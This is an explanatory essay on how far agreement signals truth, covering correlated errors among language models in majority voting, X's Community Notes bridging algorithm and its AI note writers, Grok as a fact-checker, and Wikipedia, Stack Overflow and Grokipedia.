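If k voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. That is k votes when ρ is 0 and one vote when ρ is 1. Kohli had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise the total above about 2.6.

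The nine models' majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted 94% for independent voters. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Combining their votes with Dawid and Skene's method instead lowered the score to 70.7%, as expected when raters share errors. Kohli's answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people on often ambiguous sentences, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings. But even on the sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes.

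*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested something close to the three-voter example from the jury theorem. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek each predicted share-price movements and were right about 60% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time. Instead it was right 59.9% of the time, no better than one model alone, because the correlation between their errors was 0.96.

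A majority vote among models can still be worth taking, but only when the user can't tell which models are strong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and their average score was about 75%, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting doesn't help.

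The other repair, the surprisingly popular rule, does no better among models. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models each question 25 times and combined the 125 votes in five ways, including this rule. None consistently improved on a single answer. On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was only 5.7%, and choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The exam's organisers had favoured questions that earlier models got wrong, and the newer models evidently gave the same wrong answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also found the rule no better than a majority vote among models. The rule depends on a minority having knowledge that the others lack, and groups of models trained on much the same text rarely include one.

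Shared text explains only part of the agreement between models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed at rates well above chance.

Forecasting is a more favourable case. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, though on only 31 questions. Human forecasters aren't independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's forecasting errors, compared with 0.77 between those of three models. By Kohli's formula, if the correlation is 0.2, a human crowd of any size is equivalent to at most five independent forecasters, while the three models are equivalent to about 1.2.

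Models do form a useful crowd in competition mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model write 12 solutions to each problem. On 30 problems from a 2024 contest, that model's most common answer was right 36.7% of the time. The answer favoured by four models from different developers was right 56.7% of the time, the highest score possible when choosing among those solutions. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was only 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

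The difference is whether models that get a question wrong tend to give the same wrong answer. A contest problem has hundreds of possible wrong answers, so models' mistakes tend to differ, and Liu found no contest problem on which all four models gave the same wrong answer. On a broad test with up to ten options per question, all four did so 14.3% of the time. New York's deadline is more like a question on the broad test. Of the 364 wrong dates in the year, one appears on many old web pages, and a model that gets the deadline wrong will probably choose that one.

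## Community Notes and agreement between opposed groups

People on the same side of politics can agree on a claim because they share a mistake, as can language models trained on similar text. A shared mistake is less likely to explain agreement between people who usually disagree, and X's Community Notes system builds on this idea. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note with links to sources, and other volunteers rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note to everyone only if it reaches *Helpful status*, which requires approval from people who tend to rate notes differently.

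Community Notes began as a pilot on Twitter (now X) in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted versions of it. The company behind X trains a version of Grok on Community Notes data, and AI now writes more than half of the notes that reach Helpful status.

### Why X doesn't count votes

A majority vote would favour whichever side has more raters. Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning volunteers rate two notes. All the left-leaning raters and none of the right-leaning ones find Note A helpful, giving it 90% approval. Note B has 70% approval, with 70% of each group finding it helpful. A majority vote would rank Note A first, whereas a bridging algorithm would choose Note B because it has support from both groups.

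X's algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. It then tries to predict every rating with one formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the generosity of this rater, u, compared with other raters.
- i_n is the helpfulness of this note, n, after allowing for who rated it.
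- f_u is the rater's viewpoint, a position on a line with zero in the middle.
- f_n is the note's viewpoint, a position on the same line.

The product f_u·f_n is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. The system receives no information about anyone's politics. It adjusts all the numbers until the predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible, which places people who rate alike near each other. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that, in practice, negative positions match left-leaning rating patterns and positive ones match right-leaning patterns.

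Once the raters' viewpoints have been estimated, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, as Selvam, Baxter and colleagues explain in *Gaming Consensus* (2026). The horizontal axis shows each rater's viewpoint, and the vertical axis shows their rating minus μ and i_u. The slope of the line is f_n, and its height at viewpoint zero is i_n.

In the example, the two groups are at −0.5 and +0.5, and μ + i_u is 0.2 for everyone. The ratings of Note A fall from 1 on the left to 0 on the right, so its line passes through 0.5 in the middle. Subtracting 0.2 gives an i_n of 0.3, with a slope of −1. The ratings of Note B average 0.7 on both sides, so its i_n is 0.5 and its slope is 0. Adding another thousand left-leaning raters who like Note A would not raise its line.

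X publishes a note only if i_n is at least 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5. Note A fails both conditions and Note B meets both. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side and runs several other checks. It normally locks a note's status after two weeks.

### Notes that run out of raters

The algorithm pulls the score of a note with few ratings towards zero, so that a handful of early enthusiasts can't get it published. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, reduces the effect to a short formula:

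i_n = r̄·k/(k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings and r̄ is the note's average surplus approval, meaning how far its ratings exceed what the raters' generosity and viewpoints would predict. The formula treats every note as if it started with about nine extra ratings of zero. Here is what it does to three notes:

| Average surplus approval | Score with 10 ratings | Score with 20 ratings | Score with 50 ratings | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
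|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 72 |

A good note can therefore fail because too few people rate it. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that were still waiting for a verdict and met every main condition except the score. About a third of them would have reached 0.40 if further ratings had resembled the ones they already had. But among the older notes in this group, 44% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

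Under this formula, a favorable rating can also lower a note's score. If a note has only just reached 0.40, a new rating less than 0.40 above the formula's prediction reduces the average and can push the note back below that threshold.

### Accuracy, effect and coverage

The notes that X publishes about COVID-19 vaccines seem to be very accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues checked notes on this subject in 2024. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97% of the notes in that study were entirely accurate, while Laprevotte gives the figure as 98%. Vaccines have a large medical literature that note writers can cite, so notes about breaking news may well be less accurate.

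Notes also slow the spread of the posts they correct. Laprevotte cites three studies in which reposts fell by 45% to 62%. In one of them, the odds that the author would delete the post also doubled. But notes take an average of 26 hours to appear, and past studies found that roughly 80% of a post's engagement had already happened by the time its note appeared. If a post has already had 80% of the reposts it would get without a note, a note that halves the rest prevents only a tenth of the total. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) also lists this delay among the system's main limitations.

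X published 10.7% of the 857,256 notes that people and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. The low rate is partly reasonable, because some notes are poor, duplicate others or correct jokes. But raters explicitly reject very few. In the January 2025 data that Selvam and colleagues used, 4% of notes were judged not helpful and 88% had no verdict.

The share of notes that X publishes depends heavily on the subject. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud but only 9.0% of those about COVID-19 and vaccines, 7.4% about elections and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. People of all politics dislike scams. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reported in 2024 that 74% of accurate notes about false election claims had failed to win enough agreement. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first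 four years, attributes this to the algorithm's design, which makes accurate notes less likely to succeed on more polarising subjects.

The share of notes that X publishes also varies by language. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, sorted 671,358 notes by language. X had published 24.3% of the Serbian notes, 16.5% of the Turkish, 7.8% of the English and 5.8% of the Polish. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no published notes. Only 391 notes were in Hindi, although India is among the countries that post most on X.

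The main problem for small languages seems to be a shortage of raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.8% of notes in Greek script and 10.9% of notes overall. When they adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate after this adjustment. Recruiting more raters should help more than lowering the publication threshold for these languages. A lower threshold would also make it easier for an organised group to publish false notes.

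### AI writes and people rate

In September 2025, X began letting outside developers run AI programs that research and write notes. A new program first has to write 50 test notes, which software checks for working links, abuse and unsupported opinion. After that, its daily limit depends on how raters judge its notes. A program with a 10% success rate can write 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% rate can write 500. X labels the notes as AI-generated and puts them through the same rating process as notes written by people, so human raters decide which ones X shows.

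Li and Bakker built one of these programs and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and write the note. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

The AI notes received higher average ratings from left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters. In the researchers' statistical model, the advantage was about 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale among left-leaning and neutral raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. The small advantage among right-leaning raters is a weakness in a system that requires approval from both sides.

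Even so, only 13.1% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.0% of the human notes, partly because the AI notes had less exposure. X let AI programs see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at once. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22. By Laprevotte's formula, a note with a surplus approval of 0.5 scores 0.43 with 51 ratings, which is enough to pass, but only 0.36 with 22, which is not.

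To remove this disadvantage, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Slightly more AI notes than human notes reached Helpful status, but that difference could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that people like AI notes at least as much as human ones, and weaker evidence that AI notes would be published more often if they had the same exposure.

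Raters credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes, and called them biased less often. But among raters with criticisms, about the same share called AI and human notes incorrect (24.0% and 22.6%), so the AI's advantage seems to come more from sourcing and tone than from accuracy. These raters were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

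Miller and colleagues describe a much larger program, the Community Writer. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok, and run the system they are evaluating. In June 2026 their program wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached Helpful status, but its notes received only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. This is partly because the program deletes its weak notes, sometimes after just three ratings.

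Across all writers, the number of notes reaching Helpful status each day rose by 86% in the first year of AI writing. Of the posts with a published note in June, 42% had no human note, published or unpublished. Miller and colleagues infer that human writers saw the AI note and were satisfied with it, but it may also be that no human writer had noticed the post. Another 30% had no AI note, so people still cover posts that the programs miss.

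Their measure of quality is the raters' verdict. The Community Writer uses a version of Grok that the company has trained on Community Notes data to write what people have previously found helpful. Another version predicts whether a draft will succeed. This is again training on human approval, but it is an improvement because the approval has to come from both political sides. A separate check compares some notes with screenshots of the pages they cite, which should catch a few that are persuasive but unsupported.

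Since February 2026, X has also had Grok draft "collaborative notes" and revise them in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and the notes improved most when someone had challenged the draft's main claim. But collaborative notes reached Helpful status less often than notes written by people or AI alone, mainly because too few volunteers took part. AI can greatly increase the supply of notes, but people still have to rate each one.

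### Grok as a fact-checker

Many people on X now skip the notes and reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and Grok usually answers within seconds. Thomas Renault and colleagues counted more than 1.5 million fact-checking requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

In *Fact-check?* (2026), Wack and Warren also had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 of the posts. Grok 3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. The fact-checkers' low agreement with one another suggests that many of the posts had no clear verdict, so the test can't show how often Grok is right when there is one. X has since replaced Grok 3.

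In a study covering January and February 2026, Wack and Warren took a random sample of requests for Grok to check posts and matched those posts with Community Notes data. Of the 29,294 posts, 15.6% had a note written by volunteers or AI, and only 3.3% had a published note. Of the posts that Grok called true or false, it called 51.4% true. When asked about a sample of these posts, Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This agreement is only modest support for Grok's verdicts because chatbots often make the same mistakes.

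Grok can confirm that a post is true, but Community Notes can't. X lets volunteers write notes saying that a post is not misleading, and they wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in the study, but X never displays these notes under the posts. Someone who doubts an accurate post therefore gets no help from Community Notes, and may even take the absence of a note as a bad sign.

Grok's answers are harder to check than notes, though. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence. The answers also depend on one company's instructions, which sometimes went badly wrong in 2025, while a note needs approval from people the company doesn't control.

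The company trains a version of Grok on Community Notes data, and that version writes notes. When users ask Grok about a post, their questions help bring the post to the AI note writers. Some people also cite Grok in their own notes. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human notes linked to Grok on X. A false answer from Grok could end up in a human note, and if raters who had also asked Grok approved that note, it could become training data for the next version.

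None of these studies traces an error all the way around this loop. The volunteers are the main safeguard, and they are independent only if they look at the evidence themselves. The two systems also overlap little, which limits the danger for now. *Asking Grok* (2026), like Wack and Warren, found that few of the posts people ask about have a published note. But when a post has both a note and an answer from Grok, a reader shouldn't treat their agreement as two independent confirmations.

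Grok may also be drawing people away from the notes. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites preliminary research in which the arrival of Grok and Perplexity on X coincided with lower use of Community Notes. The same research found that Republicans tend to choose Grok over Perplexity. If volunteers ask a chatbot instead of rating notes, more good notes will go unshown for lack of ratings, and the company will have fewer human judgements to train Grok on.

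### Biased raters and false agreement

It is hard to tell from real data whether a rater is honest, so Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated raters. When about 12% of the raters consistently marked down notes they knew to be good, every note the system published was unhelpful. These raters did not need to coordinate.

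A coordinated group could instead block the good notes from one political side and leave the other side's alone. The group had to make up between 5% and 20% of all raters to do this, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes those raters chose to rate.

X's algorithm has a filter that ignores raters who disagree too often with its final verdicts. In a simulation, the filter worked while bad raters were rare. Once there were enough bad raters to change the verdicts, honest raters seemed unreliable because they disagreed with those verdicts. Dawid and Skene's method for weighting raters can fail in the same way.

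The simulated system typically left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished even when every rater was honest. In a simpler test where every rater rated every note, it left only 1.3% unpublished, which again suggests that missing ratings are a large part of the problem.

These percentages don't apply directly to an attack on X. The system has more than a million raters, so 12% would be well over 100,000 accounts, and X has safeguards that the simulation left out. But Andreou and Sirivianos found that the most active 1% of raters cast 23% of all ratings, so a much smaller number of very active accounts might have a similar effect.

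Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, studied a threat specific to bridging. The algorithm infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, so a group could rate notes misleadingly to appear politically divided, then "agree" on a note. Using past data, they estimated that up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could pass the 0.40 threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. They tested only the core formula and didn't manipulate any notes on X.

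X introduced a defence against organised groups of raters before the research was published. It asks a random sample of volunteers to rate a note, calculates a score from their ratings alone, and withholds the note if that score differs too much from the main one. An organised group can choose which notes to rate, but not who is in the sample. X also looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Raising the threshold for all notes would be simpler, but it would delay or block good ones.

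### Meta's version

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and introduce community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta started with X's open-source algorithm. According to Truong and colleagues, volunteers had written around 15,000 notes by that summer, and Meta had published about 6% of them, or roughly 900.

Outsiders can't study Meta's system the way they have studied X's, because Meta doesn't release its data or the algorithm it now runs. The most important assessment comes from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. According to Laprevotte, the board judged in March 2026 that the system was too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation for Meta to extend the trial to more countries.

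Replacing professionals with volunteers may also make the volunteers' work worse, because some volunteers cite professional fact-checks. In Stewart and colleagues' data from X, 12.7% of notes that cited a professional fact-checker reached Helpful status, compared with 8.1% of other notes. Careful writers may be more likely to cite one, so the difference doesn't prove that the citation helped. Meta was one of the fact-checking industry's two largest sources of income in 2024, and 30% of the organisations surveyed expected to publish less without Meta's money. Only 3.2% of notes cited professional fact-checkers, so most notes wouldn't lose a source directly. The loss would be greater in languages with only one professional fact-checker.

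### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a way to publish more notes sooner. The system would compare a new note with notes that X has already published, instead of requiring a fixed score. It would use eight measures, four for each political side: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters and the number of strongly partisan raters.

The rule publishes a note if it meets four conditions:

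1. It does at least as well on all eight measures as five or more notes that X published earlier.
2. No note that X rejected did at least as well as it on all eight.
3. Its total support is above a minimum, equal to about eight typical helpful ratings.
4. It would still meet the first three conditions after one more rating of the strongest possible opposition.

The notes can be about different subjects, because the comparison only requires X to be consistent. If X accepted a note with weaker evidence of support, it should accept one with stronger evidence. This prevents an extra favourable rating from counting against a note, which can happen under the present formula.

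Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying the ratings of the 857,256 notes written from November 2025 to August 2026. The rule would have published 105,019 of them, compared with the 91,670 that X published. These included about three-quarters of X's published notes and 35,945 that X hadn't published, so using both methods together would increase X's total by 39%. When both methods published the same note, the new rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier, a small improvement on a delay of many hours. The average gain was 9.3 hours, because the rule saved a lot of time on the slowest notes.

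Laprevotte judged the extra notes by the ratings from X's random samples. Among those ratings that were clearly for or against a note, 85.8% were favourable, almost the same as for the notes that only X published (86.5%) but below the figure for all of X's published notes (90.8%). About a third of the extra notes that the rule added early no longer qualified once all the ratings were in. Waiting until the two-week lock would leave 22,351 extra notes with 91.0% approval, but by then most people would have forgotten the post.

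The rule would also make good notes harder to block but false notes easier to publish. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under X's current method. But five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%. The replay can't show how people would have reacted to notes that X never displayed, and nobody checked whether the additional notes were true.

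### When agreement and truth come apart

Agreement between opposed groups is evidence of truth because it removes one common source of error, though others remain. If left-leaning and right-leaning raters both approve of a note, partisan loyalty is unlikely to be the reason, and the quality of the note's evidence is a more likely one. In terms of the jury theorem, the raters' mistakes are closer to independent.

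Both groups can share a mistake that has nothing to do with politics. Suppose a post correctly gives 24 October as New York's registration deadline, and someone writes a note that wrongly corrects it to 9 October. Voters on the left and right are about equally likely to remember the old 25-day rule. If 70% of each group remember it and rate from memory, the false note gets the same score as Note B and X publishes it. The raters' political diversity doesn't protect against this error, but a link to the county's election calendar would if they opened it.

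A note that only one side rates highly may be propaganda, but it may also be an accurate statement about an election that the other side refuses to accept. The ratings would be the same in both cases, so the algorithm would publish neither note. So although a published note is fairly good evidence that a post is misleading, the lack of one is very weak evidence that the post is accurate. A chatbot trained to state only what both sides approve of would avoid many well-established facts.

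The groups that disagree may not be political. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted X's formula with two viewpoint numbers for each rater instead of one. The second number made predictions of unseen ratings about 6% more accurate, while a third added almost nothing. Notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine were the most extreme on the second scale. The researchers interpret this scale as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, though they did not measure trust directly.

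Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused the least division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful. But X's formula has only one scale, so it can't distinguish a mediocre note from one that people who trust institutions support and people who distrust them reject.

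If X added the second scale to the formula, it would still have to decide whether such notes need agreement on both scales or only one. If it required both, an accurate note about vaccines would need the approval of people who distrust health agencies, and fewer of those notes would appear. If it required only one, X would publish more accurate notes about vaccines, but also more false notes that only one side believes.

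## Wikipedia and other communities of editors

Raters on X mostly approve or reject other people's notes, while Wikipedia's editors can change the sentence itself. If most people remember New York's old 25-day voter registration rule, a majority vote gives the wrong deadline. On Wikipedia, one editor with a link to the current law can overturn that majority, because under the site's rules editors should go by sources and arguments, not numbers.

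People who deliberate give up the independence that the jury theorem needs, because they read each other's arguments and change their minds. In return, they gain evidence that most of them didn't have at the start. Deliberation works well when someone has the evidence and the others are willing to look at it, but badly when the most stubborn person outlasts everyone else.

### The rules on sources

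*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) describes two policies that determine which arguments count. *Verifiability* requires that readers be able to trace information to a reliable published source, which doesn't guarantee that the information is accurate. In 2012 the novelist Philip Roth tried to correct Wikipedia's account of what had inspired one of his books, and an administrator asked for a source other than Roth himself. Roth then published an open letter in the *New Yorker*, which editors could cite.

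*No original research* forbids editors from publishing their own analysis. The policy allows routine arithmetic, such as counting back ten days from 3 November, but editors may not combine two sources to reach a conclusion that neither one states.

Editors also keep a public list of sources whose reliability they have often debated. Triedman and Mantzarlis, in *What did Elon change?* (2025), counted 880 websites on it, rated from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". In the Wikipedia articles they examined, 12.7% of citations went to generally reliable sites, 2.9% to generally unreliable ones and 0.04% to blacklisted ones. Those three groups cover about one citation in six, so editors usually have to judge sources that have no clear rating.

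### One disputed sentence

Suppose a Wikipedia article gives New York's voter registration deadline as 25 days before an election, citing a 2019 state web page. An editor changes 25 to 10 and cites a county's election calendar. Nobody has to approve the change, and the article's public history keeps both versions. A second editor checks the old footnote, finds 25 days there, assumes the change is vandalism and reverses it.

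By custom, both editors now go to the article's talk page. Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can block anyone who reverses other people's edits to a page more than three times in 24 hours. On the talk page, the first editor links to a digest of state election law that dates the ten-day rule to January 2023. The second editor accepts this, ending the dispute.

A harder dispute starts when a third editor adds that mailed forms need a postmark at least 15 days before the election. The digest includes this rule, but a county notice gives only the date by which forms must arrive. Someone phones the county board and reports the answer, but editors can't cite it because readers can't check a phone call.

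The editors can ask on a noticeboard whether the digest is reliable, or open a *request for comment*, a discussion that invites outsiders and usually runs for about 30 days. Imagine that 14 people join, and nine want to drop the postmark because it confuses readers. The other five note that a published source states the rule and no source denies it. An editor who took no part then reads the discussion and writes up the result. That editor is supposed to weigh the arguments by the site's policies, so the five can win, but anyone who overrides a large majority can expect a challenge.

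The settled text might give the ten-day deadline as fact and add that, according to a summary of state law, mailed forms also need the earlier postmark. A voter learns both the rule and how well established it is, which a verdict of true or false can't convey. If the editors start fighting again, the last resort is an elected Arbitration Committee, which rules on their behaviour but doesn't decide what the article should say about the deadline.

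### How accurate the articles are

In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked scientists to review 42 pairs of articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found 162 errors in Wikipedia, about four per article, and 123 in Britannica, about three per article. They found four serious errors in each encyclopaedia. Britannica disputed many of the errors attributed to it. In 2014, researchers compared Wikipedia's drug information with pharmacology textbooks and found it 99.7% accurate but only 84% complete. Both studies are old and covered scientific subjects with good published sources and interested experts, so they don't show how reliable Wikipedia is on subjects such as minor politicians.

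Other researchers planted errors in Wikipedia and timed the repairs. Alexander Halavais added 13 in 2004, and editors removed them all within hours. But an editor who catches one false edit can look up the same person's other edits, so a batch of 13 is easy to find. The philosopher P. D. Magnus later spread 36 false claims more carefully. Between a third and a half were gone when he ended the test after 48 hours.

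Automated accounts do some of this work. According to Mehdizadeh and colleagues, they made about 16% of edits to English Wikipedia by 2009, including reversals of vandalism. Programs can easily spot obscenities but have more trouble with a plausible wrong date, which looks like any other edit. False footnotes are even harder to detect. On Chinese Wikipedia, one contributor spent years inventing episodes of medieval Russian history across more than 200 articles, with references that few readers could check. A novelist exposed the hoax in 2022.

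### Small and captured Wikipedias

Wikipedia has 68 million articles in more than 300 languages, but many of the smaller editions have hardly any active editors. One person's program wrote most of the Cebuano edition, which has millions of very short articles. In 2020 it emerged that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written a large part of Scots Wikipedia, often by replacing English words one at a time. People had read the articles for years, but too few Scots speakers were editing to stop it.

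For small languages, Wikipedia may be one of the largest bodies of text online, so models learn the language partly from it. If volunteers then use those models to translate more articles, the models' mistakes end up in Wikipedia and in the next round of training data. The main editor of the Greenlandic edition asked for its closure in 2025 over a similar problem, as people who didn't know the language were adding machine translations.

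Croatian Wikipedia had enough editors, but a group of administrators effectively controlled it from at least 2011 to 2020, according to a 2021 assessment commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia's servers. The administrators slanted articles to match the narratives of the Croatian radical right, including on the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist regime that ruled Croatia in the Second World War. They also blocked editors who objected. The problem was publicly known by 2013, when the Croatian education minister warned students against the site.

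The group didn't have to break the rule of consensus, because the editors who remained after administrators had driven out everyone who disagreed were in agreement. Requiring approval from opposed groups, as Community Notes does, wouldn't have helped much, because one of the groups had left. Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can largely understand each other but have separate Wikipedias, which also kept likely critics away. English Wikipedia is harder to capture because its editors come from many countries.

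### Circular citation

In 2008 an American student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that people also call it the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. Journalists started using the name, apparently after reading the article, and Wikipedia editors later cited a newspaper as the source. By then the sentence met the verifiability rule, and it was arguably true, since people were using the name.

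Editors can detect circular sourcing by checking dates. A newspaper article can't be independent evidence for a claim that was already on Wikipedia, uncited, when the reporter wrote it. Wikipedia's page history makes this easy to check because it records when each sentence first appeared. Chatbots make circular sourcing harder to trace, because a reporter may get the claim from a chatbot that learned it from Wikipedia. A chatbot that cites both Wikipedia and the newspaper then seems to have two sources when it has one.

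### What chatbots take from Wikipedia and what flows back

OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, had about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text in its training data. That was well under 1% of the text available, but OpenAI drew 3% of the training text from it, so training covered Wikipedia about three times and most of the other web pages less than once. Chatbots also cite Wikipedia heavily. The marketing company Ahrefs counted roughly 25 million such citations across AI systems, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026).

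A correction on Wikipedia reaches chatbots that fetch the page, but it doesn't change models already trained on the old text.

AI-written text also ends up in Wikipedia. Researchers used detection software to estimate that about 5% of new English articles from August 2024 contained a significant amount of it. In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a policy that lets administrators delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it shows clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as references that don't exist or a chatbot's remarks to its user. In March 2026, they banned the use of language models to write or rewrite article content. Editors may still use a model to copyedit their own writing or to translate from another Wikipedia.

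AI text is banned partly because models invent references or cite sources that don't support the text, which breaks the verifiability policy. Checking text that a model wrote in a minute can also take a volunteer an hour. The ban is hard to enforce against careful users because good AI text looks like good human text, but it is also less needed in those cases.

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024, and attributed the drop partly to AI summaries in search results. Programs that collect pages for AI companies had also raised its server costs. Some of those companies now pay the Foundation for a faster feed of its content, and in January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the customers.

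Almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation fears that fewer visits will mean fewer new volunteers, which is plausible because people usually read Wikipedia before they edit it. But the biggest known loss of editors came long before ChatGPT. English Wikipedia had about 51,000 regular editors in 2007 and about 31,000 in 2013, after which the number levelled off.

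### Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. The asker usually knows less about the subject than anyone else on the page but, unlike someone rating facts about an election, can test an answer by running the code.

A software update can break the code in a Stack Overflow answer, but the answer keeps its votes and the tick that marks it as accepted. Until 2021 the site kept the accepted answer at the top of the page even when readers preferred another. In a 2019 study of obsolete answers on the site, Haoxiang Zhang and colleagues found that only about a fifth were ever updated, and that more than half were probably already out of date when they were posted. A model trained on such pages can learn an old method together with the evidence that people approved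 of it.

Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. Its moderators said that too many of these answers were wrong but looked right, and that people could post them far faster than volunteers could check them. The ban was temporary at first but became standing policy. In 2023 the company told moderators to stop removing most answers that they only suspected of being AI-written, because it thought they were punishing innocent people, and many moderators went on strike.

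The ban couldn't stop programmers from asking a chatbot instead. Stack Overflow received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in the mid-2010s, but only a few thousand a month by the end of 2025. Chatbots are only part of the cause, because the decline started years before ChatGPT was released and many newcomers found the site unfriendly. R. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with similar sites, including Russian and Chinese ones whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and estimated that the chatbot cut activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% in its first six months.

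This helps most programmers because the chatbot answers at once, but it leaves the public worse off. When a new programming tool has a fault, someone may find the fix in a private conversation with a chatbot, where nobody else can read it, test it or vote on it.

### Grokipedia

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. Readers can only suggest corrections to the articles, and Grok, which writes them, decides whether to accept the suggestions.

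Triedman and Mantzarlis collected nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles within days of its launch. Of these, 56% carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia, and they averaged 90% on a measure of how similar in meaning they were to the Wikipedia versions. The rest averaged 77%, but some of them were copies too. The article on an Indian power station had no notice but reproduced a passage from Wikipedia, including the error "Commissioned on 1996".

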